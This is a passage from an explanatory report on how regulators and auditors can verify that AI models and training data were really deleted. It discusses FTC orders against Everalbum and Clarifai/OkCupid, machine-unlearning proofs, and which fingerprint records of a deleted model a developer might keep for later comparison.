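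For each deadline, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the material. A further sworn report was due after a year. The FTC could also demand records, interview staff and seek civil penalties. But the deletion clause did not require an inspection of Everalbum's drives or a list of the files it destroyed.

An oath discourages lying, but an executive who has never heard of an old backup can still truthfully swear that, as far as she knows, the company has deleted everything. The order applies to Everalbum, its staff and people acting together with them who know about the order. It probably wouldn't cover a customer who had already received a model and had no further connection with the company.

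Applied to K, the phrase "in whole or in part" would cover a fine-tune, a merge that was only 1% K and, on a natural reading, the distilled student. A developer would need the lineage graph to comply.

Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, says it deleted about three million user photos that the dating site OkCupid gave it in 2014 without users' knowledge. In late March 2026 the FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, the settlement included no financial penalty, and the FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

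PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), citing a document seen by Reuters, reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April, Clarifai separately told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on the photos and hadn't shared the data with third parties.

Clarifai had received the photos about 12 years earlier. A face-recognition model from 2015 could have several generations of descendants by 2026. A company can delete only the models it can identify, so a claim like Clarifai's can cover only the models in the company's lineage records.

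The FTC may now be less inclined to order deletion. The OkCupid settlement didn't require anyone to delete data, as Law360 reports, although such orders were common under former chair Lina Khan. On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that all options were on the table but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem".

These cases all began with personal data. An order about stolen or leaked weights would face a harder problem, because a company that had used K without permission would have a stronger motive to keep a copy.

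### Deleting data from inside a model

Machine unlearning instead aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a model that stays in use. For example, a customer might ask K's developer to remove her support chats from Support.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a developer prove that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure and that a record is no longer in the training set. Training with or without a given record can produce identical weights, so the weights aren't reliable evidence and the system relies on a cryptographic proof of the procedure instead. The researchers tested it on simple regression models and small neural networks.

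A proof about one model doesn't stop the developer from using another. Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proof of Unlearning* that a dishonest company could remove the data from a copy of the model and keep answering customers with the original. Their system uses Intel's protected memory, SGX, to show that later answers come from the updated model. They don't address attacks that steal keys through side channels, such as patterns in memory use.

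Neither method can show that the old model is gone. One technique that Eisenhofer and colleagues support, amnesiac unlearning, makes the old model especially easy to recover. It subtracts the weight changes that training made directly from the deleted record:

θ′ = θ − ΣΔ

Here θ is the list of weights before unlearning, θ′ is the list afterward, and ΣΔ is the sum of the changes made during unlearning. Anyone who keeps the changes can add them back to θ′ and recover the old model, apart from rounding. The changes work like the XOR delta that restores K from Support.

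### Keeping enough to recognize a surviving copy

If a copy of K turns up a year after the deletion, the auditor will need something to compare it with. The developer can't keep K's weights for this purpose, because then it wouldn't have deleted K. It could keep a smaller record instead, but smaller records identify fewer kinds of copies.

| What the developer keeps | Approximate size | Share of K's weights it contains | What it could identify |
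|---|---|---|---|
| Digests of K's files | Under 1 KB | None | Exact copies |
| Digests of K's 700 tensors | 22 KB | None | Resharded and renamed copies |
| The eight spectral numbers | 32 bytes | None directly | A shortlist of possible relatives |
| One million weights at secret positions | 2 MB | 0.0014% | Most quantized, pruned or lightly fine-tuned copies |
| The matrix U from one block | 470 MB | 0.34% | Most descendants with the same architecture |

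The digests are the safest records to keep but the easiest to evade. Before deleting K, the developer could compress it with a few common recipes and save the digests of the results, which would identify 4-bit copies made with exactly those recipes.

The last two records reveal a little of K, but far too little to run it. The auditor can run the exact independence test with U from just one block. If someone has reordered the units, the auditor would also need that block's G matrix, which doubles the size.

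None of these records can link the student to K. The developer could keep K's answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with the student's, but similar behavior is weak evidence of origin. If K's text carried a watermark, keeping the watermark's key would be more useful. The key contains no information about K's weights because the developer chose it at random. A separate key for a watermark in the weights could identify copies of K itself.

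A small record also limits the tests that an auditor can run later. If researchers invent a better fingerprint that depends on K's attention matrices, a developer that kept only U will not be able to use it.

The whole record needs protection, not just the list of sampled positions, because a thief with access to the record could keep altering a stolen copy of K until the copy no longer matched it.

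The order's wording determines whether the developer may keep such a record. Everalbum's order covered "models or algorithms", which probably doesn't include a list of digests. Cambridge Analytica's covered "any information or work product", which could include even a digest of a prohibited model. An order about weights should therefore specify which records the developer may keep and who will hold them. Everalbum's order is a useful precedent because it let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, if it described the material to the FTC. When that requirement ended, the company had 30 days to confirm under oath that it had destroyed the material.

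An outside party should compute the record, or watch the developer do it, while K still exists. Once the weights are gone, nobody can check that the record came from K. A dishonest developer could submit a fingerprint of a rival's model as K's and later accuse the rival of keeping a copy of K.
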